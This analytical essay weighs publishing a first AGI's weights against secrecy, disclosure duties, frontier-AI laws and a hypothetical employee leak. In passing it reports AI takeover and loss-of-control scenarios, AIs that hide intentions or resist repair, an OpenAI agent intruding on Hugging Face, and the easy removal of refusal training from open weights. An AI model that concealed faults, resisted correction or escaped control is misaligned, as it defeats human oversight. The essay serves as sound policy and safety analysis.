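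He compares a released AGI to an invasive species such as the cane toad, which multiplies because nothing in its new surroundings is adapted to it. He describes a gradual loss of control and doesn't expect a sudden attack. In his scenario, AGIs take over the work of doctors, lawyers and managers because they do it better and more cheaply, and they argue persuasively for being allowed to do more. No human institution can stop this by the time people want to.

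Competition would push owners to let their AGIs act alone, because an owner who checked every decision would lose business to one who didn't. If everyone had a copy, nobody could slow down without falling behind, and no one could make the others slow down.

Aguirre calls this outcome "virtually inevitable" if AGI is widely released, but he doesn't estimate its probability, and the outcome depends on the systems pursuing goals that their owners didn't choose. Copies also need chips, and the companies that rent out chips could refuse AI customers if they could identify them. A closed AGI might escape too, which is why Aguirre thinks nobody should build one before they can control it. His argument shows that publication makes control harder, because every owner, rather than a single holder, would have to keep a system under control, and some won't try.

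He also claims that release would put criminals and terrorists on an equal footing with governments. That is too strong if governments have thousands of times as many chips. But he adds that the United States and its allies already have excellent physicists and virologists, so they gain less from an AGI than a group with no virologists, which would get as many AI virologists as it can run.

### How far open models trail

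The developer might lose its monopoly even if it published nothing, because somebody else might publish an equally good model. Researchers estimate how soon this could happen by taking the best open model and finding the date when closed models first did as well. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as a closed model from February, so it was four months behind on that measure. Other estimates vary with the date and the ability tested:

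- In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at about three months.
- Epoch AI found an average of four months between January and May 2026, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
- In July 2026, AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.
- In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

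These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen. It suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost half, so a measured lag of four months would really be nearly eight. The lag may also be growing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Chinese companies, which publish most of the leading open models, could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter limits on renting foreign chips and on training on American models' outputs.

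How much publishing the first AGI would change depends on how long open models would take to match it. If they would reach the same level eight months later anyway, publication brings the benefits and harms forward by eight months, but it changes much more if they would never get there. The gap may not stay short, because some open developers have started to withhold models, and Davidson thinks a laboratory whose AI does its research could make years of progress in months.

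AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. When a closed model shows a new ability to break into computers, people who protect hospitals and power grids have a few months to repair their systems before criminals can download an equally capable model. If a laboratory published the weights of its AGI on the day it was finished, these defenders would not have that time.

### What harm a release adds

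The relevant harm from a release is its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. If a model explains how to pick a lock and a library book explains it equally well, publishing the model adds almost no risk. Estimating marginal risk means comparing a future with the release to one without it, which would still contain search engines, textbooks, older open models, and closed models that criminals sometimes misuse.

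Publishing a model's weights often adds little risk because a similar model is already public. But if twenty companies in turn each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little risk, although together they have added a lot. Nobody could make this argument for publishing the first AGI's weights, because nothing like it would be public. The added risk would mainly be judged against offering the same AGI as a service, with filters and monitoring.

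Those protections mostly disappear once the weights are public. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but according to AISI, people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. Aguirre points out that such limits can be removed with the same kind of training that created them, and that users published unrestricted versions of Meta's open models soon after each release. Only one person has to do this, since everyone else can download the result. A model's safeguards may also be weak to begin with. British and American government testing institutes found that those of Kimi K3, the strongest open model at the time, didn't stop it from helping with offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

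Biological weapons are the most serious worry, and there is a little direct evidence on marginal risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. All participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and they received training only in safety and the basics of using AI. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

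Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results from the trial look somewhat better for AI. In the cell culture task, 69 percent of the people with AI succeeded, against 55 percent of those without it, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards,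 they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

So the trial suggests that a model's scores on biology tests are a poor guide to how much it helps a beginner in the lab, though it doesn't show that AI was useless to novices in 2025. It is weak evidence about how much an AGI would help. The 2025 models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, while an AGI would by definition be as good at this as the best biologist. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show people what to do with their hands. An AGI could watch a beginner through a camera and correct her as she worked.

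An attacker would still have to obtain the laboratory, equipment and materials that the trial supplied, and an AGI couldn't do the physical work for them. But the trial's participants were beginners, and a trained biologist with bad intentions would be better at judging the advice and deciding what to ask next. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

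Even a small increase in the chance of a pandemic matters, because pandemics kill so many people. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, a 2025 LessWrong essay, estimates that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if nobody published such models and companies guarded their closed ones well. That average reflects no extra deaths in most years and millions in a rare year.

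The essay puts the death toll of COVID-19 at 30 million and assumes that the yearly chance of a similar pandemic would rise by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But 0.1 percent of 30 million is 30,000, so the total requires an increase about three times as large, or deadlier pandemics. The largest unknown is how many people would try to cause one. A commenter points out that terrorists have many simpler ways to kill large numbers of people and rarely use them. The author agrees that would-be bioterrorists are few but thinks a small number of barely competent attempts would be enough to justify the estimate.

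### Whether defenders would gain as much

Open weights also help defenders. The best example is from Hugging Face, after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Its security staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models. Kumari writes in *Decoded* that safeguards kept blocking the staff because the models could not tell people investigating an attack from people planning one.

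Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, which they could run on the company's own computers, to go through more than 17,000 records that an intruder had left behind. Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026) observes that the Chinese model's advantage was control rather than better performance. Nobody outside Hugging Face could decide what the model could examine, and the evidence never left the company. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable open model checked and ready before they are attacked.

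Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue concluded that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users, which gives defenders fuller access to its models. An analyst in the article suggests that American companies should expand such selective access rather than remove their safeguards. This would have helped Hugging Face if it had been approved before the attack. But Hugging Face would still have had to send the evidence to an American AI company, and the intruder turned out to belong to one such company.

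The episode is good evidence for having decent open models, but it doesn't show that anyone should publish the most capable ones. CAISI, the American government's testing institute, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, but GLM-5.2 was still good enough for the investigation.

Defenders also tend to be slower than attackers. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week but a hospital can't. He calls it an overstatement to say, as Delangue does, that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the fix becomes public before users receive it. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could work out from such a fix how to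 attack people who hadn't yet updated, for roughly $1,000 each time.

Software defenders can at least send out a repair within days once they have it. In biology the delay is much longer. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and manufacturers then had to make billions of doses. An AGI might design a vaccine within hours, but people would still have to test, produce and distribute it, while the virus would spread without anyone having to manufacture more of it. An attacker also needs to succeed only once. Someone could therefore want open models for computer security and still oppose publishing an AGI, which would be good at biology too.

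The attacker's advantage in biology isn't permanent. The LessWrong essay argues that careful checks on orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk from amateurs until AI can help invent new weapons. It also predicts that much better defences, which advanced AI might provide, would eventually remove the danger altogether. That gives the holder of an AGI a reason to use it to build these defences first and to reconsider publication once they are in place.

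### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander describes himself on Astral Codex Ten as neutral about open models, but he gives a political argument for leaving them alone for now. He thinks open weights might decide whether people enter the future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", but he doubts that governments will tolerate them for long. He says the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them, so people who worry about AI should save their political influence for dangers where the first warning would come too late.

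If criminals use open models to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, governments will act long before the internet collapses. Alexander thinks the same is probably true of bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median non-government attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, so someone who would have killed one person with anthrax might kill two. Alexander expects governments to panic at that point and ban everything.

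He gives the best counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no attack in the short time between the doubling and the thousandfold increase, in which case the first warning would be a catastrophe. He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that the hacking will alarm governments anyway.

Recent events fit his forecast fairly well. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The same month, China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Tencent and Moonshot then released models with weaker offensive abilities, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest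 model. No deaths were needed for these changes to happen. But Ding and Anderson don't show that the attacks caused the proposal, and one analyst they quote thinks China increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets. The companies also can't recall the DeepSeek model the hackers used.

That last fact limits what Alexander's plan can do for an AGI. A ban after the first small disaster works if the models already in circulation are only slightly dangerous, because it stops the next ones. If somebody publishes an AGI while other open models are several months behind, the world skips the gradual stage that was supposed to produce the warning, and the ban comes after everybody already has the AGI. Alexander also relies on closed models being about six months ahead, so that their developers can see trouble coming and help prepare for it. Publishing the most capable system would remove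 that lead.

He makes an exception for an AI that tries to take over. Such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for a small first attempt would be foolish. Anyone who thinks an AGI might try to take over can't use his essay to defend publishing its weights.

### When open release stops being worth the deaths

Despite its estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, the LessWrong essay concludes that open models at that level would probably do more good than harm, because they would help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what is coming. Its author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, and the expected share of humanity that AI will kill, by takeover or otherwise, at perhaps 20 percent.

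On these numbers, the benefits might outweigh the harms. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so open models would have to prevent only one in 16,000 of those deaths to make up for causing 100,000. But nobody can measure an effect that small, or be sure that open models wouldn't increase the deaths by the same amount instead. Publishing also helps people outside the leading companies make AI more powerful, which the essay considers probably bad. A commenter adds that safety researchers had barely used the large open models, preferring small ones that are easier to work with.

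The essay doesn't call for release, which it describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. It says a company that published such a model would be taking aggressive action on its own, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. The benefit of release would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, as Kokotajlo proposes.

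The essay predicts that open release will become harmful once models can speed up AI research considerably, perhaps making algorithms improve one and a half times as fast, or once they can copy themselves and survive without human help. It makes the same prediction, a little less confidently, about models that can speed up the development of new biological weapons. An AGI would almost certainly pass all of these thresholds. So even someone willing to accept tens of thousands of deaths for openness would not publish an AGI unless researchers had more or less solved the problem of making it safe.

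### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can compare the two dangers. Suppose that leaving the AGI with a single holder brings a 10 percent chance of disaster, the figure that Davidson guessed for a coup in the United States. Suppose also that publication would remove 30 percent of that risk, which is an invented figure. Publication then lowers the risk from 10 percent to 7, a gain of 3 percentage points. If it adds less than 3 points of equally bad risk, through epidemics, cyberattacks or AIs that nobody controls, it is better than leaving the AGI with the holder. If it adds more, it is worse. (Adding the risks together slightly overstates the total, because both disasters could happen.)

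Neither figure is reliable, so it helps to see how the limit moves:

| Chance of disaster with a single holder | Share of that risk publication removes | Risk publication can add before it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 3 points |
| 10% | 10% | 1 point |
| 10% | 60% | 6 points |
| 2% | 30% | 0.6 points |
| 30% | 30% | 9 points |

The share in the second column is the most doubtful figure. In the example at the start, the developer still had 81 percent of all running copies after publication, which suggests that it would keep much of its power. If publication mainly helped other governments dominate their own citizens, the share in the second column might be close to zero or even negative, and publication would then be the worse choice however little harm strangers did with the weights. The share would be higher if a rival with a fifth as many copies could reliably defend itself, or if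 the main danger was the holder's secrecy rather than the size of its computers.

The disasters may not be equally bad either. If the typical disaster from public weights were twice as bad as rule by a single holder, publication could add only 1.5 points to the risk of disaster before it became the worse choice. Someone might instead think a permanent dictatorship is worse than an epidemic that kills a hundred million people. If the dictatorship were three times as bad, publication could add up to 9 points.

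The calculation so far compares publication only with leaving the AGI to its holder. Suppose that several governments could share control instead, and that this would remove 20 percent of the holder's risk but add half a point through leaks and delay. The total risk would be 8.5 percent. To be safer than shared control, publication would have to add less than 1.5 points of risk, half the limit in the earlier comparison.

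People who are unsure how much risk publication would add should use the average of the amounts they think possible, rather than the most likely amount. Suppose someone considers 1, 2 and 12 points equally likely. In the first two cases, publication is better than leaving the AGI with its holder because it adds less than 3 points. But the average is 5 points, so publishing would still be a mistake.

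## Whether disclosure is a duty, and of what

A laboratory that decides against publishing its AGI's weights still has to decide how much to tell people about the system and its dangers. The arguments for guarding the weights don't settle this, because the laboratory can keep them secret and still describe what the system can do.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo once thought that openness about AGI was bad for humanity. Like Bostrom, he expected openness to intensify the race, and he thought the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. He also thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he explains why he gave up both views.

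He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He thinks a serious slowdown would take international coordination, which is hard to arrange over a system that most governments have never heard of. His main precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, which could have restrained it, partly because they feared losing their funding. Soviet spies still learned enough that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did, though one example can't show that spies always succeed.

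He also lost confidence in good people, because he expects events to be so chaotic that even decent leaders would be tempted to abuse their power. For example, leaders who never set out to become dictators might want to hand power back to the public but fear being tried for their earlier reckless decisions, so they would ask their AIs how to avoid a trial.

Kokotajlo thinks a secret project would most likely end with AI systems that surpass people and have goals their makers didn't intend, while the people in charge believe the systems are safe. Developers can find and repair many faults in an AI, but some faults would lead the system to hide them or resist repair. One such fault could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than its makers and has wide permissions. Kokotajlo compares this with rocketry. SpaceX's new rockets still blow up despite well-understood physics and detailed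 simulations, and its engineers then correct the simulations and try again. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will acquire in training, and they can't reliably measure those goals afterwards.

A few dozen people would be badly placed to catch a fault like this, however clever they were, because they would be in a hurry and judging methods they had approved themselves. Meanwhile, the army, the company's lawyers and its publicity staff would all be asking to use the system. Suppose someone proposed retraining the AGI so that people could follow its reasoning, but this would take months and make the system less capable. The leaders would have strong reasons to decide that it was probably fine already, and they would hesitate to ask outside experts because each one might leak.

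Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise publicly, before anyone has an AGI, that they won't train one in secret. Companies would also commit to publishing the best results of their internal systems once a model reached a certain score on agreed tests. This takes the decision away from leaders when they would most want to stay quiet. He estimates that disclosure and monitored access for outside researchers would together bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking the systems. He admits that the same small group would still make the decisions, and he is more confident about the danger than about his remedies.

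He excludes the weights from this, and his argument doesn't require publishing them, since outsiders can criticise a safety case by reading it. Some research requires looking inside a model, but a company could let visiting scientists do that on its premises.

### What people who face a risk are owed

Kokotajlo's argument is about consequences, so it gives a laboratory no reason to disclose its AGI if it really could manage it safely in secret. But a company may owe something to the people it puts at risk even if nothing goes wrong.

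In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years on its safety teams, offers eight principles for people who work on AGI. He defines AGI as AI roughly able to do most things a human can, a lower bar than matching the best humans. He used to wonder what he would have done as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s, when there were plausible arguments for building the bomb and for using it on Japan. He therefore wants rules that would limit the damage if the person following them were biased, misinformed or deliberately manipulated.

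He holds as a principle that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He says the case for taking a risk should count the harms to the rest of society as rigorously as the benefits, and that independent people should review it. He also thinks the benefits should exceed the harms by a wide margin, where 1.1 times isn't enough but ten times might be. A wide margin allows for errors in the estimates. If a laboratory estimates that its system will do one and a half times as much good as harm, but the true harm is twice the estimate, the system will do more harm than good.

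A tenfold margin would forbid a lot, perhaps including some things a careful laboratory should do, but Saunders's ranking of the evidence doesn't depend on the exact figure. He thinks the best evidence AI developers could realistically get is a safety case that scientists broadly accept, combined with testing. A safety argument that no outsider has examined ranks above only "vibes". It ranks below an argument in which independent reviewers have found serious holes, presumably because those holes are at least known. A laboratory that keeps its AGI secret therefore can't get the evidence that would entitle it to put other people at risk.

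Saunders also wants decision-makers to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. At a minimum, he thinks they should include people who have no money or power at stake and, when a risk faces the whole world, ideally the public and people outside the United States. He accepts that secrecy is sometimes justified, but says it should rest on a specific threat based on current intelligence rather than a general worry about enemies. A company can also ask about hypothetical cases in advance. For example, a citizens' assembly could discuss this year what a laboratory should do with an AGI, without anyone having to reveal whether one existed.

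Saunders reports that when OpenAI was drafting its rules on dangerous capabilities, a senior executive asked him whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release a system that posed a critical risk, the highest level in the rules. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing such a system unless it first reduced the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment. The chief executive still had the main say on whether a system had become safe enough.

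The idea that people deserve notice of a grave danger is familiar outside AI. In 1984 poisonous gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress required companies to tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they store and in what quantities. Residents can ask to see this information, which gives them a chance to plan an evacuation, move house or campaign for stricter rules before an accident happens.

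An AGI puts many more people at risk than a pesticide plant does, although the danger depends on what the laboratory does with it. A system that sits unused on a disconnected computer endangers hardly anyone. The duty to give notice becomes urgent when the staff put the system to work. Kokotajlo expects them to do this at once, by having it build its successors.

People must know that the system exists before they can respond to it, but that fact alone gives them little to act on. A hospital's security staff need to know whether it can break into computers like theirs, and legislators deciding whether to allow further training need to know how sure the developer is of controlling the resulting system. A duty to give people notice and a say therefore covers the system's capabilities and risks as well as its existence. Some test results would help attackers, but a laboratory could publish the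 conclusions of those tests and give the details only to officials.

The duty to disclose doesn't cover the weights. People who live near a factory are entitled to know how much chlorine it stores, but that doesn't entitle them to the chlorine itself. Publishing the weights would conflict with the reason for the duty, because the laboratory would be exposing everyone to a new danger without asking them.

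### Kant's test of publicity

Immanuel Kant proposed another test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the policy behind it could not succeed once made public. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a smaller neighbour. Announcing the plan would defeat it, because other states would unite against the large state or fight over the territory.

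A laboratory would fail Kant's test in the same way if it planned to use its AGI to become unstoppable before anyone could object, or if it hid its staff's estimate of the danger because the public would otherwise stop the project. But a laboratory that refuses to publish its weights passes easily, since companies already announce such refusals without making the weights less secure. Kant's test therefore supports disclosing the system's existence and risks, but it gives no reason to publish the weights.

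It may also allow some delay. Police surveillance would fail if officers announced it to the suspect, but a society can openly agree to allow it. Similarly, a legislature could adopt a public rule that lets any company with an AGI keep quiet for a month while it secures the weights. The company would have a good defence if the rule existed, but a weaker one if its executives merely believed that people would have agreed to it.

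Kant added that passing the test does not prove a policy just, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his intentions. A company whose AGI had already made it unstoppable could tell the world everything. The test is most useful in the early months, when other people could still stop the company if they knew.

One objection is that information is no use to people who can't resist. If the holder can overrule every government, telling people that they are dominated won't free them. This is a serious complaint about the holder's power, and it may give the laboratory a duty to surrender some of that power, but that duty is separate from the duty to tell people the truth.

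### Rivals, panic and seizure

The main objection to disclosure is that it helps competitors. A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* points out that American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Internal test results, access to the model and talkative employees would show rivals which research direction works, help them raise money, and perhaps help them train their own models on the system's outputs.

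Another commenter replies that this explains why no company wants to disclose alone, but that a rule for all companies should be judged by its overall effect. Slower rivals would make the world safer only if the leader used its extra time for safety. The same commenter thinks investors and people in the industry will mostly know what is happening anyway, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype if there is no credible source. This is another reason to disclose more than the system's existence. People will justifiably disbelieve a company that announces an AGI while it is raising money, and outside tests would help them decide whether to take the claim seriously.

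The objection applies much more to publishing research methods than to publishing risks. Kokotajlo thinks a safety case would hardly help anyone race faster. A further worry in the comments is that careful companies probably guard their secrets better than reckless ones, so a disclosure rule may disadvantage the careful ones more, which is a good reason to leave the methods out.

People may also panic. One participant in the same discussion guesses a 2 to 20 percent chance that public pressure would make spending on safety worse. Recent evidence of public reactions to worrying news about AI is mildly reassuring. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll from November's elections in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures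 restricting data centres. These responses are orderly, but an announcement that AGI exists would be more frightening than a planned data centre.

Leaders may also use the word "panic" for a decision they would dislike, such as shutting down their project. If people would stop the project once they understood the risks, the leaders have even more reason to tell them.

A more serious danger is that an announcement might lead the president to seize the system, or lead a foreign state to attack the data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. One commenter hopes that a winning laboratory would hide its AGI from the White House for the last week or two and make some of the final decisions itself, but that would leave them to a company that nobody elected. It would be safer to tell Congress, allied governments and the public at about the same time as the president, because he could take over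 a secret project more quietly than one that Congress was already investigating. The laboratory might reasonably need a few days or weeks to secure the weights first, but it would be much harder to justify nine months of silence, during which it could build stronger systems.

### What the law requires of developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would not require a laboratory to announce an AGI. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, a large developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's catastrophic risks by the time it deploys the model. Deploying a model means making it available for outsiders to use, so a company that used its AGI only internally would not yet have to publish a report.

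The state might learn something sooner, because large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. A developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it may stay silent. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would be a small sum for a company with an AGI.

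New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It requires the same transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so it probably won't reveal a secret AGI to the public either.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold for systemic risk. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets it. The Commission is supposed to publish a list of these models, and it can demand access to one to evaluate it. Developers must also assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But these duties concern models on the European market, so a laboratory that used its AGI only for its own research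 in California could argue that they didn't apply yet.

Congress may replace the state rules. The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to publish information, report incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One sponsor's office said the wider package would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. None of the package's bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

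### Whom the law lets employees tell

If the developer says nothing, the public may depend on an employee to speak. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that in 2024 Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and the risks they feared weren't illegal yet.

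SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects certain employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Sayidali and colleagues observe that without this rule, retaliation is almost impossible to prove.

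The protection has three large gaps:

- It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. All employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report that a company has violated SB 53.
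- A "catastrophic risk" has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or an AI that escapes control. A chief executive's plan to gain political power with an AGI probably wouldn't count unless it involved something of that kind. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.
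- It doesn't protect people who tell a newspaper or an independent safety group. In Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 stand accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Whatever they actually shared, SB 53 does not list such an organisation among the permitted recipients.

New York's general labour law already protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or if the person has reasonable grounds to think the danger to the public is imminent. But the directive only covers breaches of the law, so it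 may not protect an employee who reports a danger that the AI Act permits.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations, security weaknesses, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants it to also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

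None of these laws requires a developer to publish its weights or gives an employee a right to release them. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they stop insiders and outsiders from transferring unreleased weights without permission, and it counts an unauthorised release that leads to death or injury as a critical safety incident. The federal bill would protect an employee who reported that her company's weights were easy to steal, but it would not protect her for publishing them to prove it. Under the European directive, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that what she discloses is necessary to reveal a breach. Publishing an AGI's weights would almost never be necessary, because test results or internal messages could reveal the same breach without giving anyone the system.

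## Whether leaking the weights could be justified

None of these laws would protect an employee who published an AGI's weights, but an illegal act can still be right. Suppose a researcher at the laboratory believes that its chief executive is about to use the AGI to put himself beyond anyone's control, and that nobody with the authority to stop him will. She could be wrong about any of this, but assume for now that she is right about all of it, to isolate the ethics of the leak.

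### The case for a leak

The researcher has read messages in which the chief executive discusses his plan. She told her manager, who did nothing, and then the board, whose members owe the chief executive their seats. The president expects a share of the power, so federal regulators are not investigating. No other company will have an AGI for at least a year. She helped train the system, and her work is still making it stronger.

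She might argue as follows. Unchecked rule by one man would wrong everyone, perhaps permanently. She can't prevent it lawfully, because he controls the people who could act. She helped bring it about, so she has more responsibility than a bystander to stop it. If everyone had the weights, other governments, companies and citizens could defend themselves. So publishing them is morally permissible, and perhaps required.

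She can also answer the complaint that she has no authority to decide this by pointing out that he has none either. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, which is about state secrets, not AI, the philosopher Candice Delmas (2015) thinks that nobody has a duty to respect the way a tyrant allocates power, and that people have a right, and perhaps a duty, to interfere with it.

Some invented numbers show how much it helps her case to assume she is right. Suppose the plan has a 90 percent chance of succeeding if nobody acts, and publishing the weights would cut that chance by 30 percent, to 63 percent. Publication could then add up to 27 percentage points of equally bad risk before it did more harm than good. The limit was 3 points when the chance of disaster was only 10 percent. Anyone who accepts her assumptions therefore can't reject the leak just by pointing out that public weights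 are dangerous.

Very little has been published in defence of leaking an AGI's weights. Goertzel and Howard want developers to be open, which is different from wanting employees to overrule them. The closest thing to a defence is a few forum posts and comments suggesting that weak security at AI companies might have some advantages. One commenter finds it plausible that leaks would do more good by cutting the companies' profits than harm by spreading their models, but still favours work on securing the weights, especially in the long run.

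### Whether leaks would slow the race

*Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the argument about profits by comparing two extremes. If anyone could easily steal any model, nobody would gain money or military advantage by training one, so only a philanthropist who wanted everyone to have AGI would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a huge incentive to race. The author concludes that each improvement in security may make racing a little more attractive.

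The author also notes that investors have not behaved as this reasoning predicts. Governments could probably already steal models from the leading laboratories, so investors should have refused to fund AGI, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. One likely explanation is that a thief gets the weights but not the chips, customers or staff, so the original developer can still make a lot of money. The post leaves misuse aside, but its author says people who worry mainly about misuse have a much stronger reason to want good security.

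The argument also concerns leaks that investors expect before they pay for training, whereas the researcher would leak a finished AGI, after they had spent the money. Her leak would discourage them from funding the next system only if they expected more leaks, and the company would probably respond by guarding its weights better. Meanwhile, its rivals could use the AGI for their own research.

Suppose the laboratory needs 8 months to build a much stronger successor. A rival is 18 months from having an AGI, and would then need another 10 to 40 months to build the successor. Without a leak, the laboratory could spend 20 months on safety work and still finish no later than the rival (18 plus 10, minus 8). After a leak, the rival would have an AGI immediately, so the laboratory could spend only 2 months. The chief executive in this story wouldn't have used the extra time for safety, so the loss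 matters less than usual, though it would matter to whoever replaced him.

Some people add that governments race hardest when they don't know what their rivals have, so a leak might calm them. But a leak would also give them a copy of the AGI, which they could use to build a better one. Inspectors, like those who check nuclear arsenals, could probably provide most of the same reassurance without handing over the weights, although they would have to make sure that the company was showing them its best model.

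### De George's conditions

Business ethicists often use a test from the American philosopher Richard De George, who was writing about engineers and other workers in large corporations. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his wording. Employees may go public with information about a product's safety if:

- the product will do serious and considerable harm;
- they have told their superiors about their concerns;
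- they got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors and have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

They have a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

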